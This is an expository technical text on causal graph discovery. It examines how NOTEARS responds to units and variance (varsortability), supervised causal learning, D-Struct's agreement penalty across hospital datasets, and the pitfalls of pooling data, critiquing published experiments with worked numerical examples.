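GES moves between separate graphs one edge at a time. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, replaced this with the minimisation of a smooth function. Their learner, NOTEARS, represents a graph over d variables as a table of weights W with d rows and d columns. The entry in row i and column j is the strength of the effect of variable i on variable j, and a zero means that there is no arrow. NOTEARS looks for the weights that minimise

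(1/2n) · (sum of squared prediction errors) + λ · (sum of the absolute weights)

where n is the number of patients. Each variable is predicted from its parents by a linear formula. A variable without parents is predicted by its mean, so its whole variance counts as error. The second term favours graphs with few arrows, and λ sets how strongly.

Left alone, this formula would let every variable help to predict every other, which produces cycles. NOTEARS therefore requires that

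h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0

Here W∘W is the table with every entry squared, exp is the matrix exponential, and tr sums the diagonal entries. The kth power of W∘W has a non-zero diagonal entry only if some walk of k arrows leads from a variable back to itself. The exponential sums all the powers, dividing the kth by k!, and subtracting d removes the zeroth power's contribution. Squaring stops positive and negative weights from cancelling. So h is zero exactly when the graph has no cycles.

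For two variables with weight a on X → Y and weight b on Y → X, h equals 2cosh(ab) − 2. With both weights at 1, h is about 1.09. If b shrinks to 0.1, h falls to 0.01, and it reaches zero only when one of the arrows disappears. Because h changes smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can reduce it. NOTEARS starts with a light penalty on h, increases the penalty step by step until the cycles are gone, and then deletes every weight below a threshold, usually 0.3.

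In simulations by Zheng and colleagues, NOTEARS matched a fast version of GES on sparse graphs and clearly beat it on dense ones. On ten-variable graphs, where another program can compute the exact minimum, its solutions were close to that minimum.

The threshold on edge weights can by itself produce different graphs for two populations. Suppose that one unit of exercise adds 0.25 units of sleep at one hospital and 0.35 at another, and that exercise and the noise in sleep have a variance of 1 at both. NOTEARS with a threshold of 0.3 omits the arrow at the first hospital and keeps it at the second, no matter how many patients they have. With enough patients, PC would find the edge at both.

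### A change of units can reverse an arrow

Suppose that Y = X + noise, where X and the noise each have a variance of 1. Y then has a variance of 2. In the graph X → Y, the error for X is its whole variance, 1, and the error for Y is the variance of the noise, also 1. In the graph Y → X, the error for Y is 2, and predicting X from Y leaves an error of 0.5. Now record Y in units twice as large, so that every value is halved:

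| | Error with X → Y | Error with Y → X | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 1 + 1 = 2.0 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | X → Y |
| Y halved | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | Y → X |

The correlation is 0.71 in both cases and the independence pattern is the same, but the arrow has flipped. In general, the error for Y → X minus the error for X → Y is r² · (variance of Y − variance of X), where r is the correlation. A learner that minimizes squared error therefore always picks the variable with the smaller variance as the cause. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) derives this rule.

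NOTEARS can also give different answers at two hospitals that use identical units. Let Y = ½X + noise at both, with a noise variance of 1, and let X have a variance of 1 at hospital A and 4 at hospital B. At A, the total squared errors are 2.0 for X → Y and 2.05 for Y → X, so NOTEARS draws the correct arrow. At B, they are 5.0 and 4.0, so it reverses the arrow, even though Y depends on X in the same way. If the coefficient were 1 or more, Y would always vary more than X, and NOTEARS would draw the correct arrow whatever the variance of X.

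Kaiser and Sipos (2021), in *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery*, simulated 1,000 cases with four variables and found that rescaling the variables could reverse arrows in the graph NOTEARS learned. On the original data, NOTEARS came close to the true graph. After they divided each variable by its standard deviation, NOTEARS reversed the arrow between the first two variables, while LiNGAM returned the same DAG both times. When they multiplied the fourth variable by increasingly large factors, up to 32, it changed from a source, with arrows only leaving it, to a sink, with arrows only entering it. They point out that rescaling every variable could produce any causal order.

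### Varsortability

NOTEARS is sensitive to variances, and Reisach and colleagues explain its early success by the way researchers simulate data. In linear models, variances tend to grow along the arrows. Their measure of this tendency, varsortability, is the share of directed paths whose first variable has a lower variance than the last. A value of 1 means that sorting the variables by variance gives a correct causal order, and 0.5 is the value expected by chance.

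Benchmarks usually draw the weights at random with absolute values between 0.5 and 2, so about two thirds of those values exceed 1. In simulations of this kind, varsortability averaged above 0.94. Reisach and colleagues wrote a deliberately naive learner that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. On the raw simulated data, it did about as well as NOTEARS. After they standardised the data so that every variable had a variance of 1, both learners did badly.

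*The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) has since reported the same pattern in a larger benchmark. For ten variables, rescaling the data raised the average SHD between NOTEARS's graph and the true graph from 1.3 to 13.4, while the SHDs of PC and GES stayed at 15.0 and 7.7. The benchmark also counts how many of the 90 ordered pairs of variables a graph can give the wrong intervention effect for. NOTEARS's count rose from 9 to 68 after rescaling. PC's count was 72 both before and after, the same as for random graphs.

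Real data may not have high varsortability. Reisach and colleagues give the example of a darts player whose distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from the target. Both distances are in centimetres, but the effect may well vary less than the cause. Reisach and colleagues also found a varsortability of only 0.57 in the best-known real test case, the measurements of proteins in human immune cells that Sachs and colleagues published in 2005.

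Standardising doesn't make NOTEARS reliable, because it removes the clue without supplying another. With two standardised variables, the errors in the two directions are equal, and Kaiser and Sipos conclude that the direction is then a matter of chance. Standardising doesn't make a simulated benchmark fair either. Reisach and colleagues show that correlations between neighbours in a simulated chain tend to get stronger along the arrows, so a rule that points the arrows towards the stronger correlation does better than guessing even on standardised data. The rule works at hospital A in the earlier example, where the correlations along exercise → sleep → mood were 0.71 and 0.82, but it fails at hospital C, which has the same correlations and the opposite arrows.

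### Why squared error goes wrong, and a repair

Varsortability doesn't explain everything. Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, constructed a three-variable model in which the variances do increase along the arrows and squared error still prefers a wrong graph:

V = ½U + noise

W = U + ½V + noise

U has a variance of ½, and the noise has a variance of 1 in V and ½ in W. The true graph has a total error of 2.0, and reversing the arrow V → W lowers it to about 1.92. NOTEARS returned the wrong graph in all 100 simulations, each with a million cases. Ng and colleagues prove that parameter settings like this one fill a non-zero volume of the parameter space, so the failure is not a rare coincidence like an exact cancellation.

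Ng and colleagues' alternative explanation is that squared error suits only models whose noise terms all have about the same variance. If the variances are equal, the true graph has the lowest error in a large sample, and small differences between them do no harm. Standardising the data creates large differences. Ng and colleagues simulated 50-variable graphs with equal noise variances, and after they standardised the data, the largest noise variance was on average about 2,000 times the smallest. The same explanation applies to the two hospitals above. X has no parents, so its own variance counts as noise, and at hospital B it is four times the noise variance of Y.

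The obvious fix is to let each variable have its own noise variance, as a Gaussian likelihood does. This in effect compares the product of the errors, where NOTEARS compares their sum. The product is the same for X → Y and Y → X in all three cases. It is 1 × 1 and 2 × 0.5 in the original units of the first example, 1 × 0.25 and 0.5 × 0.5 with Y halved, and 4 × 1 and 2 × 2 at hospital B. Changing units or the spread of X therefore no longer favours either direction.

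Deng, Bello and colleagues (2024), in *Markov Equivalence and Consistency in Differentiable Structure Learning*, combine this likelihood with a smooth penalty that nearly counts the arrows, whereas NOTEARS's penalty depends on the size of the weights, which changes with the units. They prove that, with enough data and a small enough penalty, the best-scoring graphs are exactly the DAGs with the fewest arrows that can produce the distribution. If the distribution is faithful, these graphs make up the true equivalence class. For linear Gaussian models, standardising the data leaves the set of best graphs unchanged, even in a finite sample.

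So the repaired learner should, in principle, carry over as well as PC does, with the same exceptions. In the physiotherapy example, where the two effects of exercise on mood cancelled, it would choose the false collider, as PC did, because the collider has two arrows and the true graph has three.

These guarantees hold for the best-scoring graph, which gradient descent may not find. In experiments by Deng and colleagues, standardising the data barely affected their learner on graphs of ten variables but made it somewhat worse on graphs of 50. They attribute this to the difficulty of the search. On standardised data, NOTEARS and two similar learners did no better than an empty graph.

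### Several minima

The objective can have several local minima, points from which every small change makes it worse. In the first example, the correct arrow has an error of 2.0, the reversed arrow 2.5 and the graph with no arrow 3.0. To get from the reversed arrow to the correct one without creating a cycle, a search must first shrink the reversed arrow's weight to zero, which raises the error from 2.5 to 3.0.

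NOTEARS avoids some of this by allowing cycles early on. Kaiser and Sipos tracked its weights as it ran and found that the first step fitted arrows in both directions, then the growing penalty on cycles pushed one of each pair to zero. The first step largely determined the final graph, so when the two directions fit almost equally well, small differences between two samples can decide which arrow survives.

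Results are worse on larger graphs than in the ten-variable tests that led Zheng and colleagues to judge the problem minor. Ng and colleagues tested GOLEM, a gradient-based learner, in the version that allows unequal noise variances, on a million cases from sparse graphs of 50 variables. The average SHD between its CPDAG and the true one was 120, while an empty graph would have scored 50. PC scored 1.6, so the data clearly contained enough information to recover the graph. Ng and colleagues suspect that the many minima caused GOLEM's errors, although its penalty on the size of the weights may have contributed.

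Berrevoets and colleagues argue that learners such as NOTEARS are not transportable partly because they can end in different minima, particularly from random starting points. They built D-Struct to address this. The linear version of NOTEARS normally starts with every weight at zero, so running it twice on the same data should give the same graph. Nonlinear versions model the mechanisms with neural networks that start at random, so different runs can end in different minima. An analyst who finds that two hospitals' graphs differ should therefore first rerun the learner on one hospital's data with a new start.

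### Networks trained on simulated data

Supervised causal learning treats the whole task as prediction. Researchers simulate thousands of datasets from known graphs and train a neural network to output the graph when given the dataset. The approach is also called amortised causal discovery, because the network is trained once and then processes each new dataset quickly. Training does not force the network's output to depend only on the independence pattern. The network can use any regularity in the simulations, including the kind that Reisach and colleagues found, and may fail on a population that lacks that regularity.

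Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test Time Training for Supervised Causal Learning*, measured how much this matters. They simulated six kinds of test data, combining three types of mechanism (linear, smooth random curves and polynomials) with two types of graph (edges placed at random, or a few hubs with many edges). They then trained networks on 2,000 datasets that either matched the test data or differed from them in one respect. The score is the AUROC, the chance that the network rates a real edge as more likely than an absent one. A score of 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. For a network that predicts edges without directions, the results were:

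| Training data compared with test data | Average of the six tests | Lowest of the six |
|---|---|---|
| Same graph type, mechanism and noise | 93.0 | 81.4 |
| Different graph type | 79.6 | 65.8 |
| Different noise distribution | 79.8 | 60.0 |
| Different mechanism | 67.7 | 58.4 |
| All components present, but never in this combination | 77.5 | 64.4 |

Changing the mechanism lowered the score most. When tested on smooth curves in graphs with hubs, the network scored 100 after training on the same kind of data and 66.5 after training on polynomials. Changes in noise matter more for transportability, though, because two hospitals with the same biology could easily have different noise. With linear mechanisms in graphs with hubs, changing the noise lowered the score from 100 to 84, even though a new noise distribution almost never changes the independence pattern.

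According to Deng, Zhang and colleagues, *Demystifying Amortized Causal Discovery with Transformers* (Montagna and colleagues, 2024) attributed poor generalisation mainly to components missing from the training data and recommended more varied simulations. In the last row of the table, the training data included every type of graph, mechanism and noise, yet the network still lost about 15 points on new combinations. Dilution may explain some of that loss, since only a third of the mixed training set shared the test data's mechanism, while the matched set consisted entirely of data like the test data. Training on a mixture that included the test combination would have separated the effect of dilution from the effect of unseen combinations.

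### Adapting to the data at hand

AVICI is a publicly available network of this type, trained on a very wide range of simulations. Deng, Zhang and colleagues compared it with other learners on simulated smooth curves, which resemble its training data, and on 853 of the Sachs measurements. These measurements cover 11 proteins, and the correct answer is taken to be the network of interactions that biologists agree on. The score here also depends on the direction of the arrows.

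| Learner | Simulated smooth curves | Sachs proteins |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 61.1 | 67.1 |
| NOTEARS | 80.5 | 61.8 |
| AVICI | 97.8 | 62.3 |
| Adapted network, random start | 88.4 | 58.6 |
| Adapted network, random start, longer search | 89.1 | 71.9 |
| Adapted network, NOTEARS start | 91.8 | 78.9 |

AVICI was almost perfect on the simulations and worse than PC on the proteins. The adapted networks in the last three rows are the paper's own proposal, which trains a new network for each dataset:

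1. Take a starting graph, either random or from another learner.
2. Make 2,000 random changes of one edge each, tending to keep those that fit the data better without adding too many arrows.
3. For each of the last 200 graphs, fit the mechanisms to the real data and simulate a new dataset from the result.
4. Train a network on these 200 pairs of graph and dataset, then apply it to the real data.

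For ten variables this takes about half an hour. The training step seems to add something beyond the search, since the best graph the search found for the proteins scored only 66.6, against 78.9 for the network.

The gain on the protein data is large, but it comes from one dataset with one agreed answer, and it depends on the starting graph. From a random graph, the method did worse than PC until the researchers extended the search to 5,000 changes. The best result started from NOTEARS, whose own graph can change with the units of measurement. The researchers also tested accuracy, not whether separately trained networks produce the same graph. Two hospitals would each train their own network, and nothing in the method encourages their graphs to match.

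*Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to experiments on discrete variables. It trains networks to predict only the skeleton and the colliders, then works out the other directions that follow from them. This avoids training a network to predict arrows that the data can't determine, which are the ones most likely to depend on arbitrary details of the simulation.

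The older learners had also done poorly on the protein data. Zheng and colleagues tested NOTEARS and the fast version of GES on 7,466 measurements, against an agreed network of 20 edges. Both had an SHD of 22, worse than the 20 that a graph with no edges would have scored.

### Training on many populations with a shared structure

So far, the training data and the test data came from unrelated graphs. A network might do better if it learned from many populations that have something in common. Yin, Gao and Yu (2025) present such a network, ADAG, in *Learning Causal Graphs at Scale*. They describe it as a first step towards a foundation model for graphs, meaning a large pretrained model that others can apply to new data without further training. They train ADAG on at least 70,000 simulated populations, using NOTEARS's squared error and acyclicity function, so training doesn't require the true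 graphs. They then apply it to 1,000 new populations.

In one setting, every population has the same DAG and only the strengths of the effects vary. With 20 variables, ADAG's average SHD from the true graph was 0.24, compared with 3.59 for NOTEARS run separately on each population. ADAG was also less sensitive to small samples. With five variables and 25 cases per population, the version of ADAG trained on 100 cases averaged an SHD of 0.13, while NOTEARS averaged 1.19.

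This setting comes close to the question of the two hospitals, but it is easier than it looks because the training and test populations have the same DAG. A program that memorised that DAG and ignored its input would get a perfect score of 0. ADAG first had to infer the DAG from unlabelled data, which is an achievement, but its success on new populations doesn't show that it infers their graphs from their data.

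In the other setting, the network cannot simply memorise a graph, because the populations have different DAGs. They share only a causal order, so no arrow runs from a later variable to an earlier one. With 20 variables, ADAG's SHD was 0.22 and NOTEARS's was 2.70. The network must decide which arrows are present in each population, but it can learn their directions once and reuse them. The independence pattern often leaves these directions undetermined, so the shared order supplies the hardest part of the answer. Both settings also used simulations with equal noise variances and weights between 0.5 and 2, the conditions under which squared error works best.

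The paper's test on the protein data has the same limitation. There were too few real populations to train on, so Yin and colleagues simulated 100,000 DAGs that all followed the causal order of the agreed protein network. With 100 real measurements, ADAG reached an SHD of 13, while NOTEARS had an SHD of 19 and needed all 853 measurements to match ADAG. But ADAG's training had the correct order built in, which a researcher studying an unknown protein network would not have.

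## Can a learner be made to return the same graph on every dataset?

NOTEARS can return different graphs for two hospitals with the same mechanisms. D-Struct, which Berrevoets and colleagues propose, addresses this by training one copy of the learner per hospital and penalizing the copies for disagreeing. The copies then usually agree, but their agreement alone is little evidence that their graph is correct, because agreeing on a wrong graph would also reduce the penalty. The evidence is mixed on whether the agreed graph is closer to the truth.

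### How the copies influence one another

Suppose K hospitals have each supplied a dataset. D-Struct works with any gradient-based learner, such as NOTEARS, and trains K copies of it. Copy k sees only the data from hospital k and has its own table of weights Aₖ. It minimizes

(the learner's usual loss on dataset k) + α · ‖Aₖ − Ā‖²

where Ā is the entry-by-entry average of the K tables, ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, and α sets the strength of the penalty. At every training step, D-Struct recalculates Ā and treats it as fixed while each copy moves towards it. After training, it averages the tables once more and deletes every weight below a threshold, which leaves a single graph.

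Suppose one unit of exercise adds 0.25 units of sleep at hospital A and 0.45 at hospital B. With a threshold of 0.3, separate runs of linear NOTEARS would omit the arrow at A and keep it at B. If D-Struct's penalty moves each weight three quarters of the way to their average, the weights become 0.325 and 0.375, and both copies keep the arrow. The average is 0.35 with or without the penalty, so in this case training separately and then averaging would give the same final graph.

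The penalty matters more when the copies would otherwise end in different minima. Suppose one copy learns X → Y with a weight of 0.8 and another learns Y → X with the same weight. Their average has a weight of 0.4 in each direction, and both edges survive the threshold, forming a cycle. When Berrevoets and colleagues set α to zero, the average of three independently trained graphs was not a DAG in either example they show. With the penalty, the three graphs were similar and their average was a DAG.

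The best value of α depends on K, because the penalties add up across copies. Berrevoets and colleagues chose α by comparing the learned graphs with the true ones. Researchers with real data don't have the true graph, so they would need another way to choose α.

### What the guarantee covers

The paper proves that minimizing the penalty to zero makes the learner transportable. The penalty is a sum of squares, so it is zero only if every term is zero, which means all the copies have the same table, A₁ = A₂ = … = Aₖ. Equal tables give equal graphs, as Definition 1 requires.

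The result doesn't guarantee that training will bring the penalty to zero, because each copy also has to fit its own data. It also doesn't guarantee that the agreed graph is correct, since the penalty would be zero even if every copy returned an empty graph.

D-Struct can even replace a correct graph with a wrong one. In the earlier example with Y = ½X + noise, NOTEARS drew the correct arrow at hospital A and reversed it at hospital B, where X varied more. If D-Struct's penalty is strong enough to force both copies to use the same weights, the graph with the lowest total error has the arrow reversed at both hospitals, because their squared errors add up to 7.0 for X → Y and about 6.3 for Y → X.

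Requiring equal weights is also stricter than requiring equal graphs. Suppose a drug raises blood pressure by one unit at hospital A and lowers it by one unit at hospital B. Both hospitals have the arrow drug → blood pressure, but its weights average to zero, so linear D-Struct would omit it. The nonlinear versions of NOTEARS avoid this problem because their tables record the size of each dependence but not its sign.

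D-Struct assumes that all the datasets share one true graph. If hospital B's doctors have removed the effect of age on blood pressure, the weight of that arrow might be 0.8 at A and 0 at B. The average is 0.4, so the final graph includes the arrow for both. If a third hospital has also removed the effect, the average falls to 0.27 and the arrow disappears for all three, including A.

### Making several datasets out of one

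Most researchers have only one dataset. Berrevoets and colleagues therefore draw K overlapping subsets from it, each with a different distribution, and give one to each copy:

1. Sort the rows by their values, so that a row's position says something about the patient.
2. Choose K beta distributions over the positions. A beta distribution covers the range from 0 to 1, and its two parameters determine where it is concentrated.
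3. For each row and each distribution, scale the density at the row's position to a number between 0 and 1, and include the row in that subset with that probability.

With three copies, the parameters could be (1, 3), (3, 3) and (3, 1), which favour the start, middle and end of the sorted file. If we divide each density by its maximum, a row one tenth of the way down enters the three subsets with probabilities of 0.81, 0.13 and 0.01. The subsets would contain about 33%, 53% and 33% of the rows, and about 11% of the rows would be in none of them.

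The paper doesn't define how to order rows with several variables. An ordinary sort compares the first column and uses the others only to break ties, so with continuous data the first column alone would determine the order.

This matters because drawing rows according to a variable is a form of selection. Berrevoets and colleagues intend the subsets to keep the independences of the full dataset, and they do if the sorting variable has no causes in the graph, like age. But suppose the sorting variable is a collider. Let X and Y be independent causes of Z, with

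Z = X + Y + noise

and let X, Y and the noise be Gaussian with a variance of 1. If we sort by Z and use the three beta distributions above, X and Y have a correlation of about −0.17 in the first and last subsets and −0.31 in the middle one.

Every copy's data now contain a false dependence of the same sign, so the penalty does not remove it. Whether it produces an edge depends on the threshold. If linear copies included X → Y, its average weight would be about −0.22, which is too small to pass a threshold of 0.3. If the noise in Z had a variance of ¼, the average would be about −0.32 and the false arrow would remain. Researchers can avoid the problem by sorting the rows on a variable they know has no causes, or by dividing the rows at random.

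Berrevoets and colleagues compared their subsets with random ones on ten simulated graphs, with 2,000 cases each. The average SHD from the true graph was:

| Number of subsets | Random subsets | Sorted subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 2.8 |

Sorting gave more accurate graphs overall, but also more wrong arrows. With five subsets, the false positive rate was 1.4 for sorted subsets and 0.6 for random ones. Berrevoets and colleagues suggest that the copies initially differ more when their data differ more, so their average contains more edges. Selection could be another reason, but this experiment is a poor test of it because the simulated graphs seem to have had an edge between almost every pair of variables, so selection could add almost none.

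### Agreement between two halves

Berrevoets and colleagues also ran D-Struct on the test that NOTEARS usually failed, in which 1,000 simulated cases were split into halves. D-Struct's two internal graphs were identical in eight of ten runs, compared with two of ten for NOTEARS. The average SHD between the two graphs was 0.46 for D-Struct and 1.14 for NOTEARS. An average of ten whole numbers must be a multiple of 0.1, so these averages must include more than one comparison per run or come from a different set of runs.

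The comparison is also uneven because D-Struct's copies trained together, with a penalty for differing from each other, while the two NOTEARS runs ran separately. The result shows that the penalty works as intended, but not that D-Struct would find the same graph in a new sample. If agreement between the halves is the standard, a single run of NOTEARS on all 1,000 cases does better still, because it always returns one graph for both halves.

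A stricter test would run the full D-Struct procedure separately on two non-overlapping samples and compare the final graphs. This is closer to what happens when hospital A publishes a graph and hospital B tries to reproduce it without A's data.

### Accuracy, and the score of an empty graph

The accuracy experiments all use simulated data. In most, each variable is the sum of a tanh, a cosine and a sine of weighted combinations of its parents, plus noise. Berrevoets and colleagues compared D-Struct with the learner it was built on, usually NOTEARS-MLP, which models each mechanism with a small neural network. With five variables and 1,000 cases, D-Struct's average SHD from the true graph was 2.28, against 3.67 for NOTEARS-MLP. With ten variables, it was 19.71 against 30.82. D-Struct was also about ten times faster on average, probably because each copy trains on less data.

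These numbers look like a clear win until one asks how many edges the true graphs had. The paper doesn't list this for each experiment, but one can work it out from the other reported measures. The false positive rate is useful here because it has an unusual definition. causalexplain, a Python package that contains a copy of the NOTEARS evaluation code, calculates it as

(reversed arrows + extra arrows) / (pairs of variables with no true edge)

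and replaces the denominator with 1 if it is zero. Huawei's *Source code for castle.metrics.evaluation* (2021) uses the same formula. A learner can reverse many arrows in a graph that has few missing edges, so this "rate" can be greater than 1, and in the paper it often is.

In the sparsest test with five variables, NOTEARS-MLP had an average SHD of 7.33, a false positive rate of 1.05 and a false discovery rate (the share of learned arrows that are wrong) of 0.73. If all 7.33 errors were wrong arrows, it learned about ten edges (7.33/0.73), one for every pair of variables, and about seven pairs had no true edge (7.33/1.05). The true graph would then have had three edges, and an empty graph would have had an SHD of 3.

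The same calculation gives these results for other tests. NOTEARS-SOB is a version of NOTEARS that builds each mechanism from a fixed family of smooth curves. DAGMA is a newer gradient-based learner with a different acyclicity function.

| Base learner | Variables | True edges, which is also an empty graph's SHD | SHD of base learner alone | SHD with D-Struct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOTEARS-MLP | 5 | 3 | 7.33 | 3.75 |
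| NOTEARS-MLP | 5 | 5 | 7.67 | 3.50 |
| NOTEARS-MLP | 7 | 9 | 12.88 | 8.67 |
| NOTEARS-MLP | 10 | About 19 | 30.82 | 19.71 |
| NOTEARS-SOB | 7 | 9 | 14.95 | 7.19 |
| NOTEARS-SOB | 10 | 9 | 38.33 | 29.67 |
| DAGMA | 50 | 50 | 15 | 1 |
| DAGMA | 100 | 50 | 11 | 3 |

In all the NOTEARS rows, the base learner had a worse SHD than an empty graph because it joined nearly every pair of variables. D-Struct roughly matched the empty graph in three of them, beat it in two and did much worse in one. SHD isn't all that matters, since an empty graph is useless to a doctor and D-Struct did find many true edges. But NOTEARS has a penalty on the size of the weights and a threshold to remove weak edges, so a baseline that keeps almost every edge probably has poor settings for these data. Averaging several copies removes edges that only one of them has, which could explain much of D-Struct's advantage. A higher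 threshold for NOTEARS might have done the same.

The DAGMA rows are the best evidence for D-Struct. The published table lists a true positive rate of 0 and a false discovery rate of 0.94 for D-Struct with 100 variables, but the two columns appear to be swapped. If they are, all the figures fit a true graph of 50 edges. D-Struct then found 47 of them and added no false ones, while DAGMA alone found 43 and added four false ones. DAGMA alone was already good, so the improvement can't come only from deleting surplus edges. But the table gives one number per setting with no measure of spread, so it may describe a single graph.

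D-Struct also lost some of the comparisons. With NOTEARS-SOB on five variables, the average SHDs were:

| Cases | NOTEARS-SOB | With D-Struct |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| 500 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 2,000 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

A loss at 200 cases is easy to explain because each copy gets only a fraction of an already small sample. Berrevoets and colleagues recommend more copies only when there are more cases. That explanation doesn't apply to the loss at 2,000 cases, which conflicts with their summary that D-Struct vastly improves this learner too.

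### Separate datasets with a shared graph

One experiment resembles the problem of the two hospitals more closely. Berrevoets and colleagues drew a random graph of five variables, gave it several different sets of mechanisms, and simulated one dataset from each. They did this for graphs with randomly placed edges and for scale-free graphs, in which a few hubs have many edges. The average SHDs with NOTEARS-MLP as the base learner were:

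| Datasets | Random edges: NOTEARS | Random edges: D-Struct | Hubs: NOTEARS | Hubs: D-Struct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 4.67 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 2.25 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 1.67 | 5.67 | 1.00 |

D-Struct did better in every row, and by the most with five datasets, which fits the idea that agreement across populations is informative. But the paper doesn't specify whether NOTEARS saw the datasets pooled or one at a time. Pooling would disadvantage it, since no single set of mechanisms fits data generated by several. The NOTEARS results also rise and fall as the number of datasets grows, which suggests that they depend heavily on the choice of random graphs.

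The graphs with random edges are a weak test of transportability. The reported rates are consistent with a true graph that has nine of the ten possible edges and a NOTEARS output that has all ten. With two datasets, NOTEARS got the direction of five of the nine true edges right. A learner that connected every pair and ordered the variables at random would get 4.5 right on average, for an SHD of 5.5.

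A five-variable DAG with one missing edge implies exactly one conditional independence. The argument that a graph carries over because populations share an independence pattern therefore rests on that single independence here, and most of the score depends on arrow directions. The graphs with hubs had about seven edges and are a better test, and D-Struct's strongest results were on them.

The simulation may also favour learners that use squared error. In the code that causalexplain copies, every noise term has a variance of 1 by default, and data from real hospitals need not match that. D-Struct keeps its base learner's loss and therefore its sensitivity to units. If all the hospitals switch to a unit that makes NOTEARS reverse an arrow, all the copies will reverse it, so the penalty will stay at zero.

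### Building in known independences

An appendix to the paper suggests a more direct way to make learners agree. It starts from the claim that NOTEARS can't distinguish the chain X → Z → Y from the fork Z ← X → Y. In the chain, Y depends on Z. Replacing Z by its own equation gives

Y = (effect of X on Z) · (effect of Z on Y) · X + new noise

where the new noise combines the noise in Y with the noise that Z passes on. Berrevoets and colleagues argue that both graphs are acyclic, have two arrows and fit the data equally well, so NOTEARS has no reason to prefer either.

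The last part is wrong, because the new noise is larger than the old. At hospital A, where every coefficient and noise variance is 1, the chain for exercise, sleep and mood has a total squared error of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. In the fork, the error for mood is 2, because exercise alone can't predict the noise in sleep, and the total is 4. With enough data and a small penalty on the weights, NOTEARS would choose the chain. The new noise is also correlated with the noise in sleep, which a DAG without hidden common causes doesn't allow. The fork implies that sleep and mood are independent given exercise, but they would be dependent in the data.

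The proposed remedy is still useful. If researchers already know that X and Y are independent given Z, they can fix the weights of both X → Y and Y → X at zero and leave them out of the optimization. This takes little extra work because NOTEARS already does the same to stop a variable from causing itself. In D-Struct, fixing the same weights in every copy would make the copies omit the same edges, while the remaining effects could still differ in strength between hospitals.

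The remedy depends on faithfulness, as Berrevoets and colleagues acknowledge. In the physiotherapy example, exercise and mood were independent at only one hospital. Fixing the edge between them at zero in every copy would delete a real arrow at both hospitals, including the one whose data clearly showed it.

### Agreement from a better score

A learner that finds the correct answer at each hospital doesn't need a penalty for disagreement. The likelihood-based learner of Deng and colleagues takes this approach. *Differentiable Causal Structure Learning with Identifiability by NOTIME* (2025) studies identifiability in the linear non-Gaussian setting of LiNGAM. Its abstract describes identifiability as poorly understood for differentiable learners, in contrast to constraint-based ones.

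Another approach is to look for structure that stays the same across populations. *Invariant Structure Learning for Better Generalization and Causal Explainability* (Ge and colleagues, 2023) treats each variable in turn as the target of prediction and uses the results to propose invariant causes. The paper reports more accurate graphs than those from alternative methods on simulated and real data, and better predictions when the distribution shifts.

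These ideas could work with D-Struct, which accepts any gradient-based learner. A likelihood score would remove the dependence on units, and the penalty could help when the copies get stuck in different minima. But for linear Gaussian data, the likelihood can't distinguish members of an equivalence class, so two copies could choose the chains X → Z → Y and X ← Z ← Y with equally good scores. The penalty would push them towards one of the two. The hospitals would then share a full set of arrows, but their data would support only the edges and colliders common to the whole class.

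## What is gained by learning from several datasets at once?

The way a distribution changes from one hospital to another may reveal the direction of an arrow that neither hospital's data could determine alone. D-Struct's penalty instead treats differences between hospitals as an obstacle to agreement. A learner can use these differences as evidence only if it compares the datasets, and simply merging them into one file can do more harm than good.

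### The danger of pooling

Suppose X and Y are independent at each of two hospitals, and each has a variance of 1 at both. Both have a mean of 0 at hospital A and 2 at hospital B, and the hospitals have equally many patients. In the pooled data, each variable has a variance of 2, half of which comes from the difference between the hospitals. The covariance is 1, because a patient with a high X probably comes from B and so probably has a high Y. The correlation is therefore 0.5, and PC would draw an edge between X and Y that exists at neither hospital.

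Pooling data from different populations can produce false edges, even to variables that the difference between populations does not directly affect. *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes four variables joined in a line, with an unrecorded factor that differs between populations and affects the second and fourth. When run on the pooled data, the PC algorithm adds a false edge between the second and fourth variables and another between the first and fourth.

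Pooling can also mislead learners like LiNGAM. In another of Huang and colleagues' examples, Y is 0.3X plus noise in one dataset and 0.7X plus noise in the other, with uniform distributions. Within each dataset, regressing Y on X leaves a residual independent of X. In the merged data, the fitted slope lies between the two true slopes, so the residual depends on X even though X causes Y.

Learning a graph from each dataset separately avoids these errors, but it divides the sample and discards the comparison between datasets. For example, if the treated and untreated groups in a drug trial are two datasets that record only recovery, we can learn whether the drug works only by comparing them.

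### Adding the population as a variable

The remedy is to pool the data but record which population each case came from. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen, 2016) calls this approach Joint Causal Inference, or JCI. It adds one or more label variables, such as the hospital or the treatment group, and runs an ordinary structure learner on the pooled data, including the labels. In the first example, X and Y are independent given the hospital, so PC deletes the false edge and finds that both variables depend on the hospital.

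JCI works with any learner that accepts background knowledge about the labels. Mooij and colleagues list assumptions that researchers can make or drop, depending on the case:

- No recorded variable affects the label. This is safe if the label is a patient's age group, but not if it is a treatment that a doctor chose after taking the recorded measurements.
- The label and the recorded variables have no unmeasured common cause. This is plausible if a coin toss determined the label.

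Even random assignment doesn't guarantee the second assumption. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether each plant gets sugar dissolved in water or nothing. If the data include only a label for sugar, a learner would conclude that sugar makes plants grow, when the cause could be the water. A hospital label is ambiguous in the same way, since it stands for everything that differs between the hospitals.

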